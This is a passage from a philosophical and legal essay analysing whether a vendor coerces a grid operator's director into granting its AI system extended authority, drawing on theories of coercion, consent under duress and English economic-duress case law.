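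More generally, he argues that an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting position and the person making the offer actively prevents it. Someone who removes a life-jacket from a boat, knowing that the passenger can't swim, and later sells the passenger a rescue is being coercive, even without using physical force. He is inclined to say the same of a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges sick people an outrageous price. A trader who owns the last supply only because an accident destroyed the rest exploits sick people but doesn't coerce them.

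The trader's purpose may matter too. Zimmerman compares two prosecutors who charge a suspect with drug trafficking and later offer a plea to a lesser charge. One has a strong case and thinks of the deal only after bringing the charge. The other has a weak case and brings the serious charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. It seems to Zimmerman that only the second prosecutor coerces the suspect, though he is unsure whether coercion always requires such an intention. The first prosecutor resembles a vendor that neglects the reserves to save money and then notices an opportunity, while the second resembles one that drains them to get the director's signature.

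One objection is that the vendor's offer isn't itself coercive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that any coercion lies in whatever the offerer did to keep the recipient from a better position, and that the dispute may be more verbal than substantive. The objection changes little for approvals, because anyone who reviews only the 2 a.m. conversation will miss the coercion, whether we apply the word to the offer or to the draining of the reserves.

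### The created-need argument

Zimmerman deliberately avoids relying on rights. He argues that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom, and that a moral baseline makes the charge of coercion depend on a prior dispute about who owed what to whom. But the case against the vendor can also be put in terms of rights, using Wertheimer's test:

1. The requester owed the approver a duty not to create the need.
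2. Having broken this duty, the requester owes the approver relief from the need.
3. By making relief conditional on approval, the requester proposes to withhold something it owes.

If all three premises are true, the supposed offer is a threat when judged against the moral baseline. It is coercive if the approver also has no reasonable alternative. *Coercion and Moral Responsibility* (1999), a doctoral dissertation, defends the similar idea that a coercer wrongfully takes control of something that belongs to the victim and proposes to trade it back. English contract law also has a test for cases in which one party created the other's vulnerability.

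The premise about a prior duty is easy to accept when someone throws a swimmer into the water, and it also holds if the vendor had a contract to maintain the reserves. But suppose the vendor owns a large battery, has never promised its output to anyone, and lawfully sells the stored power elsewhere on the night of the shortage. The vendor may then have helped create the need without breaking any duty to the operator.

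Zimmerman discusses a similar problem, which an editor put to him. A thief steals one of a rich man's many cars and comes to depend on it for a living. Years later the owner finds the car, takes it back, and offers to return it if the thief will do a disagreeable task. The owner has removed the thief from a position he strongly prefers, but had every right to do so. Zimmerman admits that he isn't sure whether this offer coerces. Under the rights-based argument it clearly doesn't, because the owner owes the thief nothing. In the battery case, though, many people will still feel that the vendor has done something wrong if it sold the power in order to cause the shortage.

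One reply is that everyone has a duty not to put others in serious danger to gain leverage over them. This would cover the battery case if the danger is grave and the purpose is clear, but the duty can't forbid every attempt to make a product seem necessary, since much ordinary selling does that. Another reply is that the vendor may have broken a duty to someone else, such as the public or a regulator. On Garnett's version of the rights-based account, securing agreement by threatening to violate anyone's rights can be enough for coercion. If neither reply works, the argument fails because there is no prior duty, and the pressure could still count as coercion only on an account like Zimmerman's.

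The next premise, that the requester owes relief, seems right in most cases. Someone who wrongly knocks a swimmer into the water ought to pull them out, even if the push was careless rather than deliberate, and paying damages to the family later is no substitute. The argument therefore also covers a vendor that let the reserves fall through incompetence and now demands something in return for the remedy, although no one engineered that need. However, nobody can owe the impossible. If the reserves take two days to refill, the vendor owes whatever help it can give tonight and perhaps compensation for the rest.

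The premise about withholding needs the most care, because some help can't be given without permission. A doctor who has carelessly run someone over still needs the injured person's consent to treat them. Similarly, if only the AI system can switch equipment fast enough to prevent a blackout, the vendor isn't withholding help when it asks for permission to let the system act tonight. It is withholding help if it refuses to act unless the authority lasts 90 days, or if it could help without new authority, for example by sending engineers to assist the controllers, and declines to.

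The vendor might also never state a condition, but put the 90-day document in front of the director and rely on the shortage to get the director to sign. The operator would then need to find out whether the vendor would have helped without a signature. If so, the vendor didn't propose to withhold anything, even though it wrongly created the need and the director couldn't have known that help was available.

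### What coercers do, and what coercion does

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* (Anderson, 2008) argues that accounts in Nozick's tradition pay too little attention to the coercer. They treat the coercer like a natural disaster that sets the terms of the victim's choice and then disappears. But a coercer picks a target, looks for weaknesses, and can raise the demand if the first one fails. Most coercers also have to prepare, if only by getting a weapon. Even a bluffer usually has to get a convincing fake, and relies on the reputation of coercers who had real weapons.

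This approach focuses on what the vendor did before the night of the shortage. The vendor may have sought control of the reserves, chosen an hour when few people were on duty, or prepared the document in advance. Anderson also notes that giving in can strengthen the coercer in the next encounter. A director who signs for 90 days may give the vendor more control over whether another shortage occurs.

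Anderson doesn't think coercion is necessarily wrong. A police officer who orders an armed robber to drop the gun uses much the same technique as the robber, and may be justified. Anderson's account could therefore identify coercion by a government without first deciding whether the government acted lawfully, but someone would still have to judge whether the pressure was legitimate. He focuses mainly on force and violence, and says less about how the account applies to economic power, which is what a vendor usually has.

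Garnett argues that much of the disagreement comes from using one word for two things. Coercion can be a wrong, which usually depends on rights and affects whether an agreement binds. It can also be a harm, which consists in being subject to someone else's will. A person suffers this harm when three conditions hold:

- They act because they believe it is their only way to avoid something sufficiently bad.
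- Someone else got them to act by making that belief true, or by making them hold it falsely.
- That other person's reasons for wanting the act are not simply the reasons that moved the person who acted.

The wrong and the harm can occur separately. A desperately poor man who sells a kidney for $1,000 may suffer the harm even if the buyer violates none of his rights. A customs official who threatens to seize one of a rich traveller's many neckties unless he pays a bribe wrongs the traveller, even though the traveller could easily refuse.

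These conditions work well for engineered necessity. Garnett gives the example of a traveller who changes route because a bridge is unsafe. The traveller is not subject to your will if you merely tell them about the danger, but they are if you sabotaged the bridge to make them change course, or if you lied about the danger. Sabotage corresponds to variant D and the lie to variant C. In both cases, the traveller is subject to your will even if they don't know what you did.

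His third condition also helps separate the night from the 90 days. He imagines giving a new painkiller to someone in terrible pain, partly to relieve the pain and partly to test the drug. The patient is subject to his will in the test, but not in the relief, which they both want. Similarly, the director and the vendor may both want to keep the lights on tonight, while only the vendor wants the longer authority.

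Garnett's harm is a way for a person's life to go badly, so it doesn't apply straightforwardly to an institution like the operator, though the director may suffer it. For an official approval, the wrong matters more than the harm, and the three conditions are mainly useful for identifying who arranged the choice.

### Variants B, D and F

The accounts agree most about variant B and least about variant F. The table shows whether each variant counts as coercion under each account. It uses Garnett's conditions for the harm and leaves out Frankfurt, who would find coercion only if the director had lost control of their own motives.

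| Account | B: threat to cut off a service already owed | D: real shortage that the vendor created | F: dependence without a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Yes | Only if the director knows that the vendor is threatening to withhold relief it owes | No, because nobody makes a threat |
| Wertheimer | Yes, if there is no reasonable alternative | Yes, if the vendor is withholding relief it owes and there is no reasonable alternative | Only if the vendor proposes to withhold something it owes |
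| Zimmerman | Yes, if losing the service would be bad enough | Yes, at least if the vendor wanted the leverage | Only if the vendor blocked better alternatives |
| Feinberg | Yes, if the pressure is strong enough | Yes, if the pressure is strong enough, whoever caused the shortage | Possibly, if refusing the vendor's proposal would be unacceptable |
| Garnett | Yes, if losing the service would be bad enough | Yes, as regards the 90 days | Only if someone arranged the dependence to get the signature |

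In variant B, the main uncertainty is what alternatives the director has to signing. With a week, the operator might get a court order or find another supplier. At two in the morning it probably can't do either, and a vendor that chooses that hour has itself removed those alternatives. If the service is minor, such as monthly usage reports, the director is more like the traveller with the necktie. The vendor still acts wrongly, but the director could reasonably refuse.

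In variant D, suppose the director learns a week later that the vendor drained the reserves. The discovery comes too late to meet Nozick's sixth condition, because the director didn't know of any threat when signing. Zimmerman and Garnett can say that the vendor coerced the director all along. Their answer is better here because the shortage constrained the director's choice just as much before the director knew its cause.

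Whether Variant F involves coercion depends on how the operator lost the ability to run the grid by hand. If it stopped training controllers because the system did the work better, there is no coercion on most of these accounts. Under Zimmerman's test, there is coercion if the vendor made leaving impractical, for instance by keeping the operating records in a format only its own system could read. The philosopher Joan McGregor goes further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that a stronger party coerces a weaker one that depends on it if the stronger party can influence whether the weaker one suffers a serious evil and takes advantage of this. On her view, the vendor could coerce the director even if it did nothing to cause the dependence.

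## Whether consent given under coercion has moral force

Suppose the vendor in variant B did coerce the director into signing. Most philosophers would conclude that the signature gives the vendor nothing, but some have argued that coerced agreements bind in some sense.

In *Of the First and Second Naturall Lawes, and of Contracts*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Hobbes held that agreements made from fear are binding where there is no government. He reasoned that a man who promises his captor a ransom owes the money because he gets his life in return. His earlier work *The Elements of Law Natural and Politic* argues that actions done from fear are no less voluntary than actions done from greed, so promises made from fear should be no less binding. According to Venezia (2015), in *The Hobbesian Analysis of Contracts under Coercion*, Hobbes also had a political reason: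 he thought that if fear cancelled agreements, no existing government would be legitimate and nobody would have a duty to obey one.

Hobbes's view supports the vendor less than it seems to. Someone who promises money to a thief owes it only "till the Civill Law discharge me", so a legal system can cancel a promise made out of fear. His argument also covers only promises to do what a person could lawfully have done anyway, so it doesn't support a director who hands over switches that the operator's licence reserves for human controllers.

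In *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, Gilbert (1993) argues that a coerced agreement can be a real agreement and create an obligation. She treats an agreement as a joint decision, which commits both parties until they release each other. If a trickster gets Betty to sign a contract by asking for her autograph, Betty hasn't agreed, because she never decided to sign a contract. If someone holds a gun to her head, she does decide to sign, even if every alternative is terrible. In another example, Ben agrees to marry Emily while her father points a shotgun at him. Gilbert thinks Ben has really agreed and has an obligation to keep his word, but the father may have no moral right to hold him to it, and Ben may be entitled to break it.

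Gilbert's view counts against Manson's comparison of a form signed under threat of death to a forged ticket. The director in variant B did decide to sign, and the document records that decision accurately. But it doesn't follow that the vendor may rely on the document.

Saprai's *Promising Under Duress* discusses another partial defence of coerced promises, by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. She accepts that such promises give the coercer no right to performance, but thinks they can still change what the victim ought to do if the victim initiated the promise. A vendor that brings a finished 90-day document to the control room has dictated the terms, so even this defence wouldn't apply.

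These authors mainly discuss promises, which create new duties for the person who makes them. An approval mostly releases the requester from a duty not to act, which makes it more useful to a coercer. Chwang, who accepts Gilbert's argument that people can coerce promises, observes that a mugger who takes $100 on the spot can expect to get more than one who makes the victim promise to post it. An approval is more like the cash, because once the director signs, the system can start operating switches and the vendor doesn't have to trust the director to keep a promise.

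### Lack of choice and wrongful pressure

There are two main explanations of why duress defeats consent. One is that the choice wasn't voluntary enough to count as the person's own. The other is that nobody may gain a permission by wronging the person who gives it. Both explain why consent fails in variant B, where the director has no reasonable alternative and the vendor is withholding something it owes.

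Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, tests the first explanation with two cases about a nightclub in financial trouble. In one, a customer threatens a boycott that would cost the club $1,000 in profit unless the owner lets him into the VIP area. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost the same amount. The owner gives in both times. The two choices are equally voluntary, but only the consent given to avoid the boycott is valid, so the difference must lie in what the customer threatened to do.

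Millum (2013), in *Consent Under Pressure*, contrasts a surgeon who forces a patient at gunpoint to accept an operation with natural misfortunes, which people commonly think leave consent valid. A patient with appendicitis may have no more choice than the one held at gunpoint. If a lack of acceptable alternatives were enough to make consent invalid, surgeons could never get valid consent from the patients who most need surgery.

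Millum keeps part of the voluntariness explanation by describing coercion as control. Someone who makes a powerful threat leaves the victim only one reasonable option, and in effect makes a decision that only the victim has the authority to make. A disease exerts pressure but doesn't decide anything. Weak threats don't take control either, so a robber who says "Your money or I mock you!" and gets the money has valid consent. Some powerful threats are legitimate. A woman who tells her idle boyfriend to pay rent or leave may control his decision, but she has the right to end the relationship.

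Dougherty develops the wrongdoing explanation into what he calls the Complaint Principle. Consent is normally invalid if three conditions hold:

1. The person consents only because someone attaches a penalty to refusing.
2. The person has a legitimate complaint against someone making the penalty depend on their refusal.
3. The complaint is about how the penalty changes their incentives for refusing.

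The third condition excludes wrongs that don't affect whether consent is valid. Suppose the nightclub customer had promised never to make even a legitimate threat, and then threatened a boycott. He wrongs the owner by breaking his promise, but the owner's consent is still valid. Similarly, a vendor that phones the director after promising to go through the purchasing department acts wrongly, but doesn't make refusing any worse for the director.

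The principle builds on Owens's *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise* (2007). Owens distinguishes two views of when duress invalidates a promise. The first is that it does so when obtaining the promise that way was wrong, and the second is that it does so when obtaining the promise that way wronged the person who made it. Dougherty's account is a version of the second.

Coercion can invalidate consent even if the coercer doesn't intend to manipulate anyone. In one of Dougherty's cases, a man wants to pinch someone and knows that if they refuse, he will lose his temper and smash their glasses, so he warns them out of concern. In another, the victim gives in because of what a trustworthy person has said about the man's habits. Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid in both cases. An approval could therefore be invalid if a director signs it for fear of being cut off by a vendor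 known to do this to customers who refuse, even if the vendor never mentions the possibility.

### Pressure from a third party

The two explanations give different answers when the pressure comes from someone other than the recipient of the consent. If coerced consent fails because the choice was not free enough, the source of the pressure should make no difference, but if it fails because nobody may profit from their own wrong, an innocent recipient should be able to rely on it. Contract law has its own rule for such cases, which depends largely on what the recipient knew.

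Millum's examples suggest that consent coerced by a third party has moral force in some cases but not in others. In one, a coercer threatens to beat a woman unless she gives $500 to someone else, who innocently puts the money in his mattress. If she escapes and asks for it back, he should return it, so his innocence doesn't make the transfer valid. In another, the coercer will beat her unless she gets a tattoo from a particular parlour. The tattooist can't protect her in any other way, and she asks him to go ahead. He seems to do nothing wrong by tattooing her.

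Millum argues that her consent is invalid in both cases, but that the recipient may act on it if doing so is a reasonable joint decision, meaning one the two would reach if each took the other's point of view as seriously as their own. He gives the example of a woman who must sell her bicycle for $100 or be beaten. She would most like the buyer to give her the money and let her keep the bicycle, but he needs a bicycle to get to work and can't afford one if he gives the money away. It would be unreasonable to expect her to take the beating or him to make the gift, so the sale is the best joint decision. If he could easily spare the money, he should not take the bicycle, although he might be allowed to walk away.

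Dougherty instead thinks that some consent under third-party duress is valid. In one example, a bully threatens to smash a woman's vase unless a bystander smashes her teapot. If she asks the bystander to smash the teapot, she sincerely wants him to do it, given that he can't stop the bully. Dougherty calls this an authorization and treats it as an exception to the Complaint Principle. In a contrasting case, the bully will smash the victim's glasses unless the victim asks a stranger for a pinch. Asking is enough to save the glasses, so the victim doesn't want the pinch, and the stranger doesn't have valid consent.

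Several philosophers have since defended the validity of consent in cases like the tattoo. Kiener (2021), in *Consenting Under Third-Party Coercion*, points out that the woman has no reason to resent the tattooist or demand an apology. Tattooing someone without valid consent normally wrongs them, so if he doesn't wrong her, her consent must have been valid. He concludes that coercion invalidates consent "obtained by" it but not consent "merely motivated by" it. Gerver (2021), in *Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, holds that the consent is valid if the victim's choices include every option the recipient has a duty to offer and none the recipient has a duty not to offer. Enoch (2024), in *Contrastive Consent and Third-Party Coercion*, considers a man who hires a bodyguard because of a threat, and takes it for granted that the man owes the fee. Bajaj and Tomlin (2023), in *Consenting Under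 Coercion*, argue that such consent is only partly valid.

The disagreement about validity has a limited effect on how the recipient should act, because Millum, Dougherty and Gerver would all forbid a recipient to use someone else's threat to get more than the victim would freely ask of the recipient. For an innocent vendor, this is the main restriction.

### The storm and the outside attacker

In variant A, a storm brings down the lines and nobody makes a threat. The director is like the patient with appendicitis, and both Millum and Dougherty would find no coercion that could invalidate the signature. Granting 90 days may have been a poor bargain, but that is a separate objection from coercion. A version of the voluntariness explanation based only on the director's alternatives would imply that the signature is invalid, and that nobody can validly approve anything in a serious emergency.

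Whether consent is valid in Variant E depends on what the attacker wants. If the attacker only wants a blackout, nobody has attached a penalty to refusing the vendor. The attacker has wronged the operator, but hasn't tried to influence whether it approves wider authority for the system. The director can validly accept the vendor's help for the same reason that a person stabbed in the street can validly consent to surgery.

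The case would be different if the attacker promised to restore the power only if the AI system took control, perhaps because the attacker knew how to manipulate the system. The director would then be under third-party duress. The operator would most like the vendor to help without requiring new authority. Failing that, it would prefer an authority that ends when the danger does to one that lasts 90 days. The shorter authority is preferable under Millum's test if the vendor loses nothing by accepting it. A vendor that knows about the threat and insists on 90 days is using the attack for its own benefit.

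Dougherty's test can also give different results for the night and for the following weeks. Given a threat that the vendor can't remove, the director may sincerely want the system to act that night but not want it to continue after the attacker is gone. If the attacker only checks that a signed document exists, the director may not want the system to act at all. In that case, the vendor should keep the document and leave the system's permissions unchanged.

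A vendor that doesn't know about the threat does no wrong by relying on the signature. But in Millum's $500 example, the innocent recipient still has to return any money he has kept. Similarly, a vendor that learns in week three how the attacker obtained the signature isn't entitled to authority for the remaining ten weeks. It can easily give up that authority, even though it can't undo what the system has already done.

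### Approving on behalf of others

In most of these examples, people give up their own protections, such as a right not to be tattooed, but the director's signature affects everyone who depends on the grid.

A threat to other people can still wrong the director. In one of Dougherty's cases, a terrorist will detonate a bomb in a distant city unless a farmer agrees to be pinched. The explosion wouldn't violate the farmer's rights, but the terrorist wrongs the farmer by making other people's lives depend on this choice. In variant B, the director may have nothing to fear personally but still be under severe pressure to protect hospital patients.

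A private threat is different because it sets the director's interests against those of the people the director serves. Suppose the vendor threatens to reveal the director's affair unless the director signs. The director can then avoid a private harm by giving up the operator's control over the system and the public's protection against its mistakes.

In a similar example from Dougherty, one person threatens to shoot a second unless the second kicks a third. The second person is justified in kicking the third, but the third still has a complaint and is owed an apology, and compensation if possible. Dougherty's reason is that people may not shift the burden of escaping a threat onto someone else. The public is in the third person's position, because nobody threatened it and it never agreed to bear the burden of keeping the director's secret.

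The operator has its own complaint, even if the director forgives the vendor or would rather forget the matter. Millum argues that consent is valid only if the person with authority over a decision makes it. If we extend this to organisations, the operator has to decide for reasons that concern the grid, through someone acting in the operator's interest. In the blackmail case, the director approved the deployment to keep an affair secret.

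It also makes no difference if the vendor could properly reveal the secret. Dougherty discusses a blackmailer who holds a politician's racist email. Publishing the email would be permissible, but threatening to publish it to get the politician's consent to something else is wrong. Likewise, a vendor that discovers the director has taken improper gifts may report this, and probably should, but trading its silence for an approval would be wrong. It would also keep the operator from learning that the director is unfit to give one.

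Weak private threats are a harder case. Suppose the director signs only to avoid mild embarrassment. Under Millum's account the consent stands, since we could expect the director to resist. This seems fair when people risk only their own property, but here the public would bear the consequences of the director's timidity. Dougherty sets no minimum strength for the threat, and his view gives a better result for official approvals. Such a threat still isn't duress in the legal sense, because the director has a reasonable alternative, so a rule for cancelling the approval would need another ground, such as the director's breach of duty to the operator.

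### When the director is blameless and the approval still fails

Whether to blame the director and whether to uphold the approval are separate questions. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout, explains Wertheimer's point that different claims about coercion need different facts to support them. Pressure that makes a confession invalid may not relieve someone of responsibility for a crime. Criminal law also separates the person from the act. *A Societal Reliance Theory of Criminal Duress* describes how a person who commits an armed robbery under threat of violence may avoid punishment, although the robbery is still legally wrong.

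Dougherty thinks it plausible that duress excuses wrongdoing only if the person could not reasonably have withstood it. The standard is high because we expect people to endure a lot before they harm others. He sees no reason to apply that standard to consent, where the question is whether the recipient may rely on what the person said.

Often no excuse is necessary, because the person did the right thing. Dougherty's example is someone who sets off a fire alarm to stop an attacker from smashing their foot. They are responsible for the alarm, but raising it was permissible in the circumstances. A director who signs to keep a hospital supplied may be in the same position, but that doesn't show that the vendor is entitled to its 90 days, because the vendor may have had no right to impose the choice.

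The following invented cases show how the judgments can vary.

| Why the director signs for 90 days | Was it right to sign? | Is the director to blame? | Does the vendor gain a lasting permission? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor will otherwise cut off power that it owes to hospitals | Yes, if there is no other way to supply them | No | No |
| The vendor's agent threatens to kill the director's child | Perhaps not, if the authority endangers many people | Probably not | No |
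| The vendor threatens to publish a mildly embarrassing email | No | Yes | No, on Dougherty's view |
| A storm threatens a blackout, and the director doesn't read the terms | Only for that night | Yes, for carelessness | Yes, until the operator revokes it |

Keeping the questions separate also helps an operator find out what happened. If cancelling an approval implied that the director had failed, a director who gave in to a threat would have a strong reason to hide the threat.

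### The need to make deals that hold

One objection is that victims are sometimes better off if their coerced agreements bind. Hobbes's prisoner of war wants his promise to pay a ransom to be binding, because a captor who doesn't trust it will keep him locked up. In *Credible Coercion*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2004) apply this reasoning to law. If a coercer would carry out the threatened harm, a rule that cancels the agreement may only lead the coercer to inflict the harm at once.

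Friedman, in *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?*, gives the example of Augusto Pinochet, the Chilean dictator who handed power to an elected government. Enforcing an agreement that protects a former dictator from prosecution makes it less risky for dictators to commit crimes, but breaking it gives the next dictator a reason to stay in office.

The objection is weaker against a rule that leaves victims free to make binding deals with people who didn't threaten them. The threatened man can still hire his bodyguard, and in variant E the director can still get help from an innocent vendor. A coercer can also get permission for one night without trusting anyone, because the system uses it immediately. The coercer needs a lasting commitment only for the remaining weeks, and permission for those weeks does nothing to end tonight's shortage.

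Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar themselves accept that cancelling agreements can help victims if the threat was not credible or if the law can deter people from making threats. The law may well be able to deter a vendor from spending months running down reserves to obtain an approval, since the vendor has little reason to do so if it can't keep what it gains. Elhauge (2016), in *Contrived Threats versus Uncontrived Warnings*, would treat a threat as coercive only if the threatened action wouldn't have happened had threats been impossible. By that test, the vendor in variant B is coercive if it would have kept supplying the service had it been unable to use a cutoff as leverage. But Elhauge also argues that such threats can be credible, because making a threat affects whether someone carries it out. If a vendor backs down once, customers may stop believing its threats.

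Deals made under duress also differ in who bears the loss. Hobbes's prisoner mostly pays with his own money. An amnesty for a dictator gives up the claims of the dictator's victims, and a director's approval exposes the public to risks it might have refused. Someone may benefit from being able to bind themselves, but that doesn't show that they should be able to bind others to the same extent.

Cancellation would still do harm in some cases. Suppose the vendor already controls the switches and will black out the city unless it gets an authority it can count on for 90 days. If the vendor knows that the operator can cancel the approval next week, the director may have nothing to offer that would prevent the blackout. A cancellation rule would then protect other cities from similar threats partly by exposing this one to a blackout.

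## Duress and deception in contract law

Courts already let victims of coercion cancel agreements, and have had to decide which pressure counts when both sides are businesses. For most of its history, the English law of duress covered little beyond violence and imprisonment. In the 1970s judges extended it to economic duress, which is illegitimate pressure on someone's business or finances. The leading case is now the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), in which a travel agent tried to escape an agreement with an airline. A victim of economic duress has to prove three elements:

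1. The other party made an illegitimate threat or applied illegitimate pressure.
2. The pressure caused the victim to agree.
3. The victim had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

A victim who proves all three can rescind the contract. Most disputes are about the first element.

### Causation and reasonable alternatives

How much the pressure must contribute to the decision depends on the kind of pressure. In *Barton v Armstrong* (1973), Armstrong, the chairman of an Australian property company, threatened to have Barton, its managing director, killed. Barton signed a deed that gave Armstrong $140,000 and a buyer for his shares at $180,000, but Barton also had business reasons for wanting Armstrong out of the company. The New South Wales courts held that Barton had failed to prove that the threats made him sign.

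The Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, disagreed by three votes to two. It held that Barton could escape the deed if the threats were one of his reasons for signing, even if he might have signed without them. The majority borrowed this rule from the law of fraud, where a liar can't defend a contract by showing that the victim had weightier reasons for agreeing.

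Economic pressure must be a significant cause of the agreement, while a threat of violence can contribute less. A director who was about to widen the system's authority anyway could therefore still rely on a threat of violence, but probably not on a threatened loss of service. According to *Duress by Threat* (2016), a textbook chapter, the test in American law is whether the threat led this particular person to agree, even if they were unusually timid.

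The third element limits how far a party's timidity can support a claim of duress. In the same chapter's example, a supplier that withholds goods to get a higher price isn't exerting duress if the buyer can get identical goods elsewhere. Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, review American cases in which a lawsuit or another lender counted as a reasonable alternative. In *Austin Instrument v Loral*, by contrast, a supplier demanded higher prices and threatened to stop deliveries that the buyer needed for a government contract. The New York Court of Appeals found duress because the buyer had no other way to meet its obligations.

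Kiener and Patterson think this element can exclude real victims. They imagine a manufacturer that urgently needs a machine part and a supplier that demands five times the usual price. Paying would harm the manufacturer about as much as missing its deadline, so refusing would be reasonable, yet Kiener and Patterson still regard the supplier's conduct as coercive. A director choosing between a blackout and 90 days of risky automation might face a similar choice. Courts can avoid part of this problem by asking whether the alternative was tolerable, since a ruinous option is hardly reasonable just because the other option is equally ruinous. The example is also open to dispute, because if the supplier did not cause the breakdown and owed the manufacturer no part, an English court would probably call this hard bargaining.

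### From hard bargaining to engineered weakness

English law gives businesses a lot of room to exploit each other's needs. In *CTN Cash and Carry v Gallaher* (1993), Gallaher was the only distributor in England of some popular cigarette brands. It delivered a consignment to the wrong warehouse, and thieves took the cigarettes before Gallaher could move them. Gallaher mistakenly believed that the buyer, CTN, bore the loss, and demanded the £17,000 price. CTN paid after Gallaher threatened to stop selling to it on credit.

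The Court of Appeal refused to order repayment. Gallaher was entitled to withdraw credit, both sides were trading companies, and Gallaher honestly thought CTN owed the money. Gallaher kept the £17,000 even though it knew by the time of the appeal that CTN had not owed it. One judge was uneasy about this, but the court worried that a broader rule would let businesses reopen settled accounts whenever they had a dispute.

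However, a threat to do something lawful can still be duress, which lawyers call lawful act duress. Blackmailers, for example, often threaten only to reveal the truth. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a father escaped an agreement to cover his son's forgeries because a bank had hinted that it would otherwise have the son prosecuted. Two later cases extended the doctrine to businesses, and in both the stronger party had first put the weaker one in a difficult position.

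The Privy Council's *Borelli v Ting* (2010) concerned Akai Holdings, an electronics company that collapsed in 1999 owing over US$1 billion more than its assets were worth. Its liquidators were trying to recover money for creditors and needed funds to continue, so they arranged to sell the company's stock exchange listing. The shareholders and a court had to approve the sale by December 31, 2002. James Ting, who had run Akai and long evaded the liquidators' questions, used two companies he controlled to vote against it. He had someone forge his signature on documents supporting the votes and got a messenger to swear they were genuine.

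A court would have disallowed the votes, but the first judge stood down after Ting objected, the second broke her arm, and the third stood down after further objections. On December 30 the liquidators promised to drop all claims against Ting and stop investigating him, and he withdrew his opposition. The Privy Council later held that the liquidators could cancel these promises, because Ting had left them no practical alternative and in return had only stopped doing something he should never have done. This is close to the created-need argument, in which the requester sells relief that it already owes. It also didn't matter that Ting had nothing to do with the judge's broken arm. By the same reasoning, a vendor that drained the reserves couldn't defend itself by showing that a storm then made the shortage worse.

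In *Progress Bulk Carriers v Tube City* (2012), a shipowner agreed to carry scrap metal to China but broke the contract by hiring out the ship to someone else. It promised to find another vessel and pay full compensation, so the customer didn't look for another ship. Once time was short, the owner offered a substitute only if the customer gave up every claim arising from the delay. The customer accepted under protest because its Chinese buyers were waiting. Arbitrators found duress, and the High Court upheld their decision. The owner's refusal to supply a second ship may have been lawful in itself, but its earlier breach and false assurances had left the customer vulnerable to that refusal.

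### Pakistan International Airline v Times Travel

Times Travel was a small travel agency in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but tickets on Pakistan International Airlines, then the only airline flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. Several agents claimed that the airline owed them commission, and some sued. Times Travel stayed out of the lawsuits under pressure from the airline, although its own main claim was worth more than £1.2 million.

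On September 14, 2012, the airline gave notice that it would end its contracts with its British agents at the end of October, and offered them new ones. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The contract allowed both steps. One of the agency's directors asked to take a draft of the new contract away for legal advice, but the airline refused. Times Travel signed the new contract on September 24 and gave up its claims to past commission.

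The agency, Times Travel, sued in 2014. The trial judge found that the airline had owed much of the commission, and that it had designed the notice and the new terms to make agents lose such claims. But he accepted that the airline had genuinely believed it didn't owe the largest sum. He let the agency cancel the contract, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and in 2021 the UK Supreme Court unanimously sided with the airline.

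The judges agreed that lawful act duress exists and is rare in business, but disagreed on what makes such pressure illegitimate. Lord Hodge, writing for the majority of four, found two situations where English courts had recognised lawful act duress. One is using knowledge of a crime to extract a benefit, as the bank did in *Williams v Bayley*. The other is using reprehensible means to manoeuvre someone into a weak position so that they give up a legal claim, as Ting and the shipowner did. He thought the airline had only used its power as a monopoly supplier, which was hard-nosed but permissible.

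Lord Burrows agreed with the result and much of the reasoning, but he proposed a different two-part test of illegitimacy for demands that someone give up a claim. The stronger party must have deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability, and it must have made the demand in bad faith. By bad faith he meant only that the party didn't genuinely believe it had a defence to the claim. The airline met the first part when it cut the tickets, but not the second, because its mistake about the commission was honest. He would also find bad faith where a party demands money it knows it isn't owed, even if it did nothing to create the other's vulnerability.

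The two tests diverge when the stronger party knows that it is in the wrong but uses only lawful commercial power.

| Facts | Did the stronger party create or increase the weakness? | Did it believe it was in the right? | Lord Hodge | Lord Burrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ting and the liquidators | Yes, by obstruction and forgery | No | Duress | Duress |
| The shipowner and its customer | Yes, by breach and false assurances | Apparently not | Duress | Duress |
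| The airline, as it happened | Yes, but by lawful means | Yes | No duress | No duress |
| The airline, if it had known it owed the money | Yes, but by lawful means | No | No duress | Duress |
| Gallaher, as it happened | No | Yes | No duress | No duress |
| Gallaher, if it had known CTN owed nothing | No | No | No duress | Duress |

*Constructing Lawful Act Duress* (Loke and Sin, 2022) describes the disagreement between Lord Hodge and Lord Burrows as a choice between judging pressure from all the circumstances and using a more detailed structure. Each judge thought the other's approach would make contracts less certain. Lord Burrows objected that "reprehensible" gives businesses little guidance, and that the airline's conduct seemed to fit Lord Hodge's own description. Lord Hodge saw no difference in principle between demanding that someone waive a claim and demanding a high price, which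 everyone accepts a monopolist may do. He also thought bad faith would be hard to prove, since companies often press claims without knowing whether they are valid. Times Travel's lawyer worried that a company could simply assert an honest belief. Lord Burrows answered that the less reasonable the belief is, the more evidence a court will want before accepting that it is honest.

Variant B doesn't depend on this disagreement. A vendor that threatens to cut off a service it owes is threatening to break a contract, which is the standard example of economic duress. If the director had no other way to keep the hospitals supplied that night and signed because of the threat, the operator could very probably cancel the document.

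Variant D is harder. If the vendor still has a contractual duty to restore the reserves, refusing to do so unless the director signs is another threatened breach. But it may have broken that duty months ago and now be refusing to sell emergency power, which it never promised, unless the director signs. The closest precedent is the case of the shipowner, whose earlier breach also caused the emergency, but the shipowner's customer gave up a claim, whereas the director grants a new authority. Lord Burrows's test doesn't fit the vendor's demand well, because he ties bad faith to an existing right or duty, and the vendor isn't pretending that it already has a right to the 90 days. Lord Hodge's reasoning is easier to extend, though he wanted courts to extend it cautiously. Either judge would be unlikely to find duress by the battery's owner, who lawfully sold the power elsewhere.

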